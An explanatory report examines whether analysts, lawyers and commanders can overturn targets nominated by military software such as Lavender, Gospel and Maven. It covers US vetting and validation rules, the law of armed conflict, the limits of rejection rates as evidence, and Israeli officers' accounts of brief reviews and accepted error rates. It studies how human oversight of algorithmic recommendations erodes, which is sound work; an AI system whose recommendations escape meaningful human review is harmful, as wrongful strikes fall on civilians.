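# Whether targeting analysts can overturn algorithmic recommendations

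## How a machine nomination reaches a reviewer

Military targeting means choosing which people, places and objects an armed force will attack, and with what weapons. Analysts used to do most of it by reading reports and watching footage themselves. Several armed forces now also run software over drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone records, and the software marks some of what it finds as possible targets. These machine nominations may carry a score.

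Armed forces that use software to nominate targets answer critics by saying that a human makes the decision. American military leaders have repeatedly given this assurance, according to *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Task & Purpose, 2026). Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every lethal action, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The value of this assurance depends on whether the reviewer can overturn a nomination, so that it leaves the target list and stays off unless new evidence arrives. The reviewer is the analyst, targeting officer or military lawyer who examines a nomination before a commander approves a strike.

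The software is a type of decision-support system, which offers information or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, for example to detect aircraft in air defence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts them by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Older systems followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and even a specialist may struggle to trace how an input led to an output. A reviewer who cannot retrace a recommendation has to test it against something else.

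Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a human reviewer believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce this risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

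### From the sensor to the commander

Armed forces route nominations differently and keep much of the process secret, but published descriptions agree on an outline. In an invented case, a drone films a lorry parked beside a farm building. The phone of the farmer's cousin has connected to the nearest mast every night that week. The building is already in a target database, where an analyst listed it as a weapons store some years ago.

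The footage and phone records go into storage with older material. Nobody has judged anything yet, but someone may already have assumed, for instance, that the cousin still carries that phone, and such an assumption will be hard to spot later. Next, a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to sort data into categories) labels the lorry "rocket launcher" and gives a confidence value. Another model scores the cousin by how closely his calls and movements resemble those of known fighters.

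Someone then has to decide how high a score must be before it counts. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) explains the trade-off for face recognition, where the software returns only a probability that two images show the same person. A higher threshold for declaring a match produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The same trade-off applies when software scores lorries or phone records. In targeting, a false positive can lead to an attack on people or objects that are not lawful targets, and a false negative can mean that nobody acts on a real enemy target or attack. Whoever sets the threshold is the first person able to stop a nomination, and does so without seeing it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks targets also influences which ones the user looks at.

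A nomination that clears the threshold goes to an analyst. Andersin, drawing on press interviews with intelligence officers, reports that Israeli analysts review the recommendations and sometimes send them on to commanders, though she cautions that outsiders can verify little of this. Her account implies that an analyst can end a nomination by not forwarding it, and this may be the most important stopping point. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, which would mean that most of the factual judgement is made before a commander sees the nomination.

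In American practice, an analyst who pursues the nomination compiles an electronic folder containing the intelligence, the proposed aimpoints and the legal considerations. The nomination may then go through vetting, which checks that the intelligence is accurate, and must pass validation, which checks that a strike would fit the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. The nomination can be stopped or sent back for more work at either stage. A military lawyer advises on the legal questions. The commander can approve the target, refuse it or restrict how the force may attack it. Even after approval, a drone crew can call off the strike if, for example, they see children climbing out of a targeted lorry.

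The legal magazine *JUSTICE* presents the number of people involved in Israel's procedure as reassuring. According to the magazine, the military uses AI only to gather intelligence, early in the targeting process, and later stages include corroboration and legal advisers who verify both the facts and the law. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute that such tools merely assist. They argue from reports about Israeli operations that the systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

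Software used early in the process can still determine what everyone examines afterwards. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and consider the second kind more fraught because it lets people hand over the most serious part of the decision. But they note that both kinds can make exactly the same mistake, with the same severity. If an early program wrongly places someone at a meeting, and the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all work from a folder that repeats the error, none of them has any chance of finding it. Later review adds protection only if someone brings in evidence that did not come from the original output.

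### What could prove a nomination wrong

The kind of evidence a reviewer needs depends on what the software has produced, and the farm case contains three different products.

A nomination may be an object detected in an image, such as a lorry that appears to carry launch tubes. Maven, the American targeting system, has marked potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. The label describes what is physically there, so a reviewer can check it against the same image. Better resolution may show that the launch tubes are irrigation pipes. A thermal or radar image may not fit the label, or footage from an hour earlier may show a farmer loading the pipes. This is the easiest kind of nomination to review, at least if the reviewer has the original footage and not just a still with a box drawn on it. Even then, correctly identifying a lorry doesn't establish whether it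 carries rockets or flour.

Some systems nominate people by score, and the reviewer has no image to look at. The best-known American example is Skynet, a National Security Agency program. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it reportedly processed data from Pakistan's mobile phone network to find couriers for militant groups, and gave high scores to people whose travel and contacts fitted the pattern. They add that it was probably only one part of identifying targets. The Israeli system Lavender also scores people, reportedly using phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Its companion, Gospel, covers buildings and other structures.

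To disprove a score, a reviewer needs an innocent explanation of the behaviour or a reason to think the behaviour belongs to somebody else. The nominated man may have moved house four times because of the fighting, he may have sold the phone, or a recorded call may turn out to have another man's voice on it. The score shows none of this, so a reviewer who receives only the score has no basis for challenging it. Reviewers also need particular knowledge to judge some of the evidence. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that scans intercepted speech and flags a harmless local expression as suspicious; an analyst who does not know the dialect will miss the mistake as well. It is also harder to show that a man is not a fighter than to show that he is, since a single intercepted order could confirm it but no single document can rule it out.

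The farm building is an entry in an existing target database. The software may have made no error, since it retrieved a record that was accurate when someone wrote it. To disprove the entry, a reviewer needs to know who listed the building, from what source, when anyone last checked it, and whether recent images show beds and a water tank where the record lists weapons. A sharp photograph of the building, matched perfectly to its coordinates, would not help the reviewer do this.

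An analyst who finds an error in a database entry may not be allowed to correct it. The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set out permissions for the Modernized Integrated Database, then the common American store of military intelligence. Many users could create records in their own areas, but in the controlled part only accounts with the responsible producer's code could create, update or delete a record. Users with lesser permissions had to submit a change request. These rules may have changed since 2016. They were sensible, because a database that anyone can edit soon becomes unreliable, but they also meant that an analyst could find the farm record out of date, decline to act on it, and still have to leave it in place until another organisation handled the request. Until then, any software that drew on the database could flag the building again.

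### Four conditions for overturning

A reviewer's power to overturn a nomination rests on four conditions. She needs access to the evidence behind it, and preferably to evidence from elsewhere. She needs the time and skill to judge that evidence. She needs the authority to stop the nomination, or at least to oblige someone senior to answer her rejection. And the rejection has to last. If the same building is nominated again the next day based on the same record, she has only delayed a strike. Blanchard and Bruun's shorter list overlaps with this one: challenging an output takes evidence, time and skill, disregarding it takes authority, and correcting it takes a change that persists.

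Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. A colonel with full authority and forty seconds is in no better position than a well-informed sergeant whose judgment nobody has to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues report concern that reviewers may become "rubber stamps", especially in fast-moving combat. Of the conditions, only time has a public figure. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that American forces had used AI in operations against Iran to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Review had to keep up with that pace, but the figure does not show how long each review took, because staff may have prepared many of the folders months earlier and many reviewers can work at once.

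### Why a rejection rate proves little

If reviewers reject one nomination in eight, that rate is weaker evidence of their power to reject than it seems, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with good evidence rejects 125 of them, 80 wrong and 45 right. A reviewer with no evidence also rejects 125, but at random, which on average removes 12.5 wrong nominations and 112.5 right ones.

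| Hypothetical case | Reviewer with evidence | Reviewer choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 80 | 12.5 |
| Right nominations rejected | 45 | 112.5 |
| Rejection rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrong nominations passed | 20 | 87.5 |
| Wrong share of everything passed | 2.3% | 10% |

Two review processes can have the same rejection rate but let through different shares of wrong nominations. If each rejects 12.5 percent of 1,000 nominations, 2.3 percent of the 875 that pass may be wrong in one case and 10 percent, the software's error rate before review, in the other. If reviewers reject *R* of *N* nominations, and *W* of all the nominations and *w* of the rejected ones are wrong, the wrong share of what passes is (*W* − *w*) / (*N* − *R*). *W* and *w* can't be determined from the rejection rate, *R* / *N*, alone.

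Comparing rates over time has the same problem. Suppose someone raises the software's threshold so that only 20 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, and the first reviewer is as good as before, catching 80 percent of the wrong ones and rejecting 5 percent of the right ones. She now rejects 16 wrong nominations and 49 right ones, or 6.5 percent of the total. Her rejection rate has nearly halved, and an outsider might accuse her of growing lazy, although only 4 of the 935 nominations she passes are wrong. Judging her fairly would require knowing which nominations were right, both among those she passed and among those she rejected. The rejected ones are especially hard to check, since few people go back to investigate a target that nobody struck.

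In research on human reliance on machines, automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who agrees with the software 98 percent of the time may therefore be biased or reasonable, depending on how often the software is right and whether she catches its mistakes. Public debate focuses on automation bias, with good reason, because it lets wrong nominations through and leads to wrongful strikes. Aversion also harms people, because a reviewer who rejects a correct warning about a rocket launcher leaves it free to fire. A unit that measures diligence by the number of rejections will encourage her to reject correct warnings.

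No armed force appears to have published its reviewers' rejection rate, let alone counts like those in the table, so the evidence on whether reviewers can overturn a nomination is indirect. Some of it comes from written rules, accounts by Israeli and American officers who have worked with these systems, and the inquiry into the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. There are also cases in which junior analysts or lawyers objected, and disciplinary records that bear on who takes the blame. Psychologists have tested how people treat machine advice and what they need to see in order to question it. Some civilian professions count how often people override their software, and researchers have studied how prolonged reliance on automation affects skill. There are also tests of devil's advocates and red teams, people assigned to argue against a conclusion or attack a plan.

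## What written rules require for approval and for rejection

An analyst who doubts a nomination is bound by the law of armed conflict, which limits what anyone may attack, and by their own armed force's procedures, which set out who approves a target and what an objector must do. American procedures are the easiest to examine because some are public in full. When the Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted its warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can, in extreme cases, harm the United States and its allies strategically. The Joint Staff has since replaced that edition, so current rules may differ. Written rules also set out only what staff may or must do, and don't record how often analysts have voted against a target or what happened to their objections.

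### The burden of proof in law

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Under article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Under article 52(3), if there is doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

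The objector therefore does not legally have to prove anything. If the evidence against the farmer's cousin leaves his status in doubt, he counts as a civilian, and whoever wants to strike him has to remove the doubt.

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol. In the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It reversed that position in July 2023. Under the revised text, commanders and other decision-makers must presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

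None of these texts defines doubt as a probability. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applied only if substantial doubt remained after the available information had been assessed, and that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a nomination is in doubt merely because the software that produced it is wrong one time in ten.

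The law also allows a commander to act despite an analyst's doubts, provided that he has heard them and his own judgement is reasonable and honest. An earlier error can prevent such doubts from arising. The presumption in Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, but the database lists the farm building as a weapons store, so someone who trusts that record may never ask whether the presumption applies.

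### Vetting

Under the 2016 standards, any combatant command, military service or agency could nominate a target for development. The responsible joint command then had to independently check whether the target's folder met the standards. If it fell short, the folder went back to the nominator with detailed feedback explaining why.

So far the procedure agrees with the law, since the nominator has to make the case. A machine score alone would probably fail this check. A sample folder in the standards identifies its sources by report number, originator and date, and a score supplies none of these, although an analyst could cite the phone records behind it. The Joint Staff did not require a senior signature for a refusal at this stage, so a fairly junior reviewer might be able to stop a nomination. However, she would be refusing it because the folder was inadequate, and the nominator could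 improve the folder and try again.

If the commander wants the target vetted, the command next sends the folder to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. It may also invite other agencies to take part. The agencies check nine elements, including the target's location, function, significance and sources. They vote on whether the folder describes the target accurately, and leave any concerns about attacking it for validation.

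Concurring without comment is the only vote an agency need not explain. It may also concur with comments if it has found minor errors or has something to add. If it disagrees with the description, it votes nonconcur and must give a rationale. If it lacks the expertise or intelligence to check the description, it abstains and must give that as the reason.

Requiring a rationale seems fair, because a commander can do little with an unexplained refusal. The objector also doesn't have to prove that the target is civilian; an agency could presumably write that the sources were too old to support the description.

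The abstention rule is more worrying. Suppose the National Security Agency holds no intercept that connects the farm building with any armed group. The legal doubt remains, but the agency abstains. A folder with one concurrence and three abstentions therefore contains no objection, even though three of the four agencies had nothing to support it. An agency that had searched and found nothing where it would have expected to find something could still vote nonconcur on that ground, but the rules leave it to the agency to make that argument.

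Comments may also have little effect. In the Joint Staff's sample folder on a fictional shipping company, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency concurs but recommends relabelling an "Unidentified Area" as a "Recreation Area" and adding it to the collateral damage considerations. The folder's entry for those considerations still lists none submitted during vetting. This may be a drafting error, but the agencies could not modify the target intelligence during a vetting session, so in a real case someone else would have had to act on the comment.

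Some of the rules did put the burden on commands that wanted to move quickly. Agencies normally had ten working days to review a batch of about 20 targets, and a command that wanted faster answers or a larger batch had to justify the request. It could demand a reply within 48 hours, but citing "operational necessity" was not enough. If an agency didn't reply, the command could not record an abstention. It had to document its attempts to get a vote and tell the officer responsible for validation that none had come. At 20 targets a batch, the 2,000 targets in Iran would have filled 100 sessions, whenever the agencies held them.

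A commander could also skip vetting. The Joint Staff advised against this in 2016, warning that it could significantly increase operational risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main American doctrine on joint targeting, described vetting as optional and recommended it for targets that the commander considered at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses. It added that the agencies' responses do not restrict a commander's authority to attack, so the vetting rules would leave him free to proceed even after four votes of nonconcur.

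The Joint Chiefs had a sensible reason for limiting vetting, since vetting every target would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the doubtful ones. But somebody has to recognise which targets are doubtful, and an outdated record written with confidence gives no sign that it needs checking. Because the 2018 doctrine does not require vetting for every target, a lack of vetting before a strike, including the one on the school in Minab, would not in itself breach it.

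### Validation and the commander's signature

A commander cannot skip validation. Under the 2016 standards, a nomination remained a "candidate target" until a designated authority validated it. The joint force commander was ultimately responsible for validation but could delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The legal adviser could recommend against a target or propose restrictions, but the validating officer made the decision.

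Validation happens twice, first to admit a target to the lists that planners draw on and later to clear it for attack. Staff then combine the chosen targets into a prioritised list, explain the selection to the commander, and ask for approval. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president. By this measure approval is harder than rejection, because a strike needs a senior officer's approval and he can stop it just by withholding that approval.

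The way the commander makes that decision weakens the safeguard somewhat. The commander approves, refuses or modifies the draft list. One signature can approve every target on it, but to remove the farm building, the commander has to pick it out and ask for a change. A commander who has no reason to look at that entry will approve it along with the rest.

Each target should also come with the nominating unit's reasoning, linking the target to the effect the commander wants. The doctrine was evidently written for human nominators. Dorsey and Bo examine how the legal duty to take precautions works across the stages of this targeting cycle, and warn that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort human oversight when software takes part. If software makes the nomination, an analyst may end up writing the reasoning afterwards to justify a conclusion she did not reach herself, and the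 completed folder could look much the same as one in which the reasoning came first.

### What happens if nobody acts

Procedures also differ in what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to examine 40 chosen at random. She judges all 40 correctly and, on average, finds 4 wrong ones. If every strike needs her approval, the force attacks 36 real targets, makes no wrongful strikes and leaves 54 real targets alone. If every strike proceeds unless she vetoes it, the same 40 judgments result in attacks on 90 real targets and 6 wrongful strikes.

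The veto arrangement is easiest to justify where delay is most dangerous, as in air defence. The American Patriot system uses it in automatic mode. It is much harder to justify for a farm building, because the building won't move and the decision can wait.

A target already on a list can stay there without anyone making a decision. In the American system, a listed target has a currency date, after which its supporting intelligence counts as too old. The table compares this arrangement with approval and veto.

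| | Strike needs approval | Strike proceeds unless vetoed | Target stays listed until removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | No strike | The strike goes ahead | The target remains available until its currency date |
| Reasons for rejecting | An agency must explain a vote of nonconcur | The objector must persuade someone quickly, or hold the veto herself | The command must record why and when it removed the target |
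| Senior decision | Needed to approve | Needed to cancel, unless the operator or crew may do so | Needed to remove |
| Extra work for the objector | Little, since delay also prevents the strike | Finding the error before the weapon arrives | Noticing the change and taking it to the right officer |

Planned American strikes start under the approval arrangement, so the farm building is not attacked unless the commander approves the list. Once the order has gone out to an aircrew, the arrangement is closer to a veto, because the attack will go ahead unless someone stops it. The Joint Chiefs expected staff to confirm earlier decisions about planned targets at this stage, and to change or cancel them if necessary. Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol likewise requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. "Apparent" sounds like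 a higher standard than doubt, although the presumption of civilian status still applies.

Under the doctrine, if staff cannot identify a potential target that appears during an operation, they keep looking. They may also discard it or put it on the no-strike list, which records people and objects protected from attack. But when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow much shorter coordination and approval. This leaves less time for anyone outside the aircraft to object.

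### Making a rejection last

Each joint command sets a limit on the age of the intelligence supporting a listed target. When the intelligence exceeds that limit, staff must notify the validation authority and remove the target from the list. They should then vet and validate the target again before restoring it. This rule favours caution because nobody has to show that the old information is wrong, but its strictness depends on the limit the command chooses. For the annotated images in target folders, the 2016 standards required revalidation only every five years in long-term planning, unless other rules or operational needs called for an earlier review. In a crisis, staff had to revalidate the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations began.

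Before the currency date, a target needed fresh vetting only if someone had observed a significant change in its function. If a family has moved into the farm building and nobody has looked, the old entry stands. An analyst who notices the change has to persuade the validation authority to remove the target, and the command must then record when and why it was removed. Removing a target is easier than adding one in one respect, because it doesn't require another vote by the intelligence agencies. But the Joint Chiefs cautioned commanders to consider the wider effect of a removal, because losing one target might make a whole list ineffective and force planners to choose a different set. An analyst with a well-founded objection may therefore also have to justify the damage to the plan.

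Rejecting a candidate before it got onto a list had a more limited effect than it appears, because another planning team could nominate the candidate again. A candidate that failed validation came off all the target lists "for the corresponding planning effort", and the Joint Staff did not prescribe any list for rejected candidates. The validation results went into the database, where a later analyst could find the earlier refusal if she looked.

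The no-strike list offers more lasting protection, but to put the building there, someone has to characterise its function as protected under the law or the rules of engagement. Of all the steps in the procedures, this one comes closest to making a dissenting analyst prove that the building is not a military target. Doubt alone may keep it off this week's strike list, but to keep it off next year's she will probably need positive evidence of what it is, such as beds, a water tank and children in the yard. The building can still lose its protection if the enemy starts using it.

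### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American requirement for human judgement is in a separate document, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government white paper that described "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every case. The clause is also about a weapon's design, and an operator may still approve every attack without exercising the judgement that the design allows.

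The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to people, and cannot launch anything itself, therefore appears to fall outside it, however closely strikes follow the recommendations. If engineers connected the same software to a launcher so that a nomination could set off an attack, the combination would be a weapon system and the directive would apply. Dorsey and Bo object to this kind of division, arguing that debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons while decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention. They urge regulators and armed forces to address both. The law of armed conflict binds a commander who relies on such software, but it contains no rules about how designers should present a nomination or how long a reviewer should have to assess it.

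The directive's January 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September, and directed it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

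The Senate Armed Services Committee used the same phrase in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would oblige the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than requiring a design that allows judgement. The relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to decision-support systems, depending on the definitions in any final law. They would not necessarily help an analyst who wanted to reject a nomination, since a commander who overruled her would also be exercising human judgement.

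## Accounts from Israeli officers and military lawyers

The most detailed accounts of people reviewing algorithmically recommended targets in wartime come from Israel. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, draws on six intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), published in The Washington Post, draws on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many of them spoke anonymously, and one cited an Israeli law that makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. The military denies much of what the officers say. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military who speaks under his own name, argues that the officers leave out the later stages of review.

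### What a Lavender reviewer could refuse

In earlier wars the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders. Before a strike on one of them, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank and find out where he lived and when he was at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to +972 Magazine, the army extended the category to everyone in Hamas's military wing. The category then covered tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked, and Lavender supplied the names. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

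The officers said that once the army had approved sweeping use of Lavender, nobody had to ask why the software had picked someone or read the raw intelligence about him. For alleged junior militants, the reviewer only had to check that the person was male, for instance by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on this check, while the Post's sources said that vetting a nomination could take from three minutes to five hours.

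A reviewer could therefore reject a nomination if she heard a woman's voice. This check had some value because the voice was evidence from outside the score. It would reveal that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. It would also not show that Lavender had mistaken someone for a militant because he was a policeman with similar calls or a man with the same name and nickname.

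Staff could also hold back a strike for reasons unrelated to whether the man was a fighter. Permission to bomb him still depended on how many civilians the strike would probably kill. Two sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians. B. said that it dropped to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and that the army then raised it again. The army also avoided striking junior militants in high-rise buildings because doing so would have required an expensive precision bomb. Some nominations must therefore have lapsed without a strike, but the officers describe no step at which a reviewer had to consider whether the target was the wrong man.

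Software could supply the civilian estimate as well. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had used a program to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby phone mast with the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed a green light if occupancy was 25 percent or less. A green light was enough to pass the building to a commander. The soldier was stunned at how crude the method was, since it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

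### An error rate accepted in advance

According to +972 Magazine, the army gave its approval after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. If that rate held across the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly identified.

There are reasons to think it did not hold. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The people checking the sample could also have missed some errors. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the checkers used the same loose label, they would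 have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

Two of the officers defended the reliance on statistics. One said that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time, and that for junior militants the army had to accept the software's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His concern is reasonable, because a grieving reviewer with a recording and a name may well approve everything put in front of him. But it is at least as much a reason to improve the check as to weaken it, and the check that remained still depended on the same soldiers.

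The policy also changed what a reviewer would have needed to show to object to a target. Legally, doubt about an individual counts in his favour, but one source said that under the protocol, reviewers went ahead even if they didn't know the machine was right about someone, because they knew it was statistically fine. A reviewer could not object on the grounds that the software was wrong one time in ten, because her superiors already knew and accepted this. She would have needed a specific fact about the man, and nobody required her to look for one.

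+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, who said that people decide how such systems are used. The reviewer's superiors made several of the most important decisions here. The reviewer could not restore the old definition of a human target, and even a careful reviewer applying the new definition would still have approved as targets people whom the old one excluded.

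A rejection would not necessarily have reduced the number of wrongful strikes either. C., another officer, said that if an attack on a junior target fell through, nobody minded, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". B. described superiors shouting for more targets. Under that kind of pressure, the name that replaces a rejected one is likely to have a lower score, and so is more likely to be wrong.

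One source said that relatively low-ranking officers could decide to add people to a system that tracked targets to their homes. He said that when the pace of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people "of my own accord". B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. At 50 a day, one reviewer would need about 24 days to check each of those 1,200 people once.

### What the analyst saw and what the commander saw

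Before the war, the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, but it cut this to one when the war began, according to The Washington Post. Even one piece is more than the officers who spoke to +972 described, and the Post's sources suggest that practice varied. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. A person familiar with the work thought it acceptable to halve the checks in wartime, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

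Some units went beyond listening to a man's voice to identify him. They obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes and used face recognition to compare them with pictures in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate to the soldier who described this, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody had confirmed that the people in the photographs were still active militants. A correct match confirms that the man in the house is the man on the list, but it doesn't check his score or show that he belongs on the list.

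According to the Post, an individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders could not tell from their reports whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former senior official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew. The former officials do not say exactly when this was the practice, and it may have begun well before the war. It meant that the commanders who had the authority to refuse a nomination saw no difference between a weak prediction and a well-sourced report, while the analysts who could check the evidence had limited authority.

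A commander who had known that a finding came from software could have asked whether the software interpreted Arabic correctly and whether its data was sound. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language systems could not interpret key slang words and phrases. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst who knew Arabic well might catch the error, but the signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, had cut Arabic specialists as it hired engineers. The underlying data could also have flaws that an analyst would not find by clicking through the software. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

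### Gospel and the review of buildings

A reviewer can often check a building that Gospel recommends as a target more directly than a score given to a person. According to The Washington Post, engineers trained one image-recognition program to search satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst can look at the same photographs and decide whether the fabric is there.

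Other nominations may depend on who visits a place, though one reserve officer has pointed out that a place popular with militants may just be a very good restaurant. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, infers from public descriptions that Gospel proposes an address if several intelligence reports on a militant mention it. He thinks the address would probably be the family home. A photograph of the building would not help a reviewer, because the question is what the militant does there.

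The formal procedure for buildings gives the reviewer more information than the officers describe having with Lavender. An analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, relay the military's assurance that Gospel shows the analyst the information behind a recommendation in an understandable form, so that he can examine the intelligence independently. A commander may also disregard its recommendations. Mimran and Dahan accept that automation bias is hard to avoid when commanders must decide quickly in intense fighting.

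A senior reserve intelligence officer has said that Gospel itself enforces a rule of two independent sources that nobody can waive. If he is right, the standards for people and buildings diverged at the start of the war, because commanders could order a looser requirement for Lavender. However, he also said that users could lower the minimum score for a Gospel nomination to be worth investigating, which would send weaker candidates to the same analysts. Nor would the two-source rule rule out a restaurant that militants visit, since two independent sources could confirm the visits.

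Some of the engineers found analysts harder to convince than the phrase "rubber stamp" implies. They have described analysts who distrusted a bare probability and redid the work from scratch, and others who stopped using a system because its ranking didn't fit what they knew. The engineers responded by showing analysts that a respected targeting officer had already looked at the nomination. This may have been reasonable if her judgement was good. But an analyst who accepts a target because he trusts her is relying on a colleague instead of the software, without examining the evidence again himself.

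Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Mimran gave a lower figure in *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. He said the system produces about 200 targets in a week to ten days, which would take 20 to 30 officers around 300 days. He sees this speed as protection for civilians. He said that in past campaigns the military used up its best targets within the first three or four weeks and then relied on weaker intelligence, whereas Gospel's two-hundredth target is as good as its first.

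On that view, a full target bank makes refusal easier because a commander who turns down a doubtful building has others to choose from. That would be true if demand stayed fixed, but B.'s account of Lavender suggests that demand rose with supply and that the army lowered its threshold when supply ran short. He was talking about people, so his account doesn't show that the same thing happened with buildings. The Post does report that the military turned to Gospel when its target bank ran low, to keep up the pace of the war.

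### The army's reply and the target room

The Israel Defense Forces told *The Guardian* that under its directives analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own further restrictions. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system in question was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

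The military's denial that software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people make the final decisions, which supports the military on that point. The military's statement about independent examinations is harder to test because it describes what the directives require, while the six officers described what they said happened.

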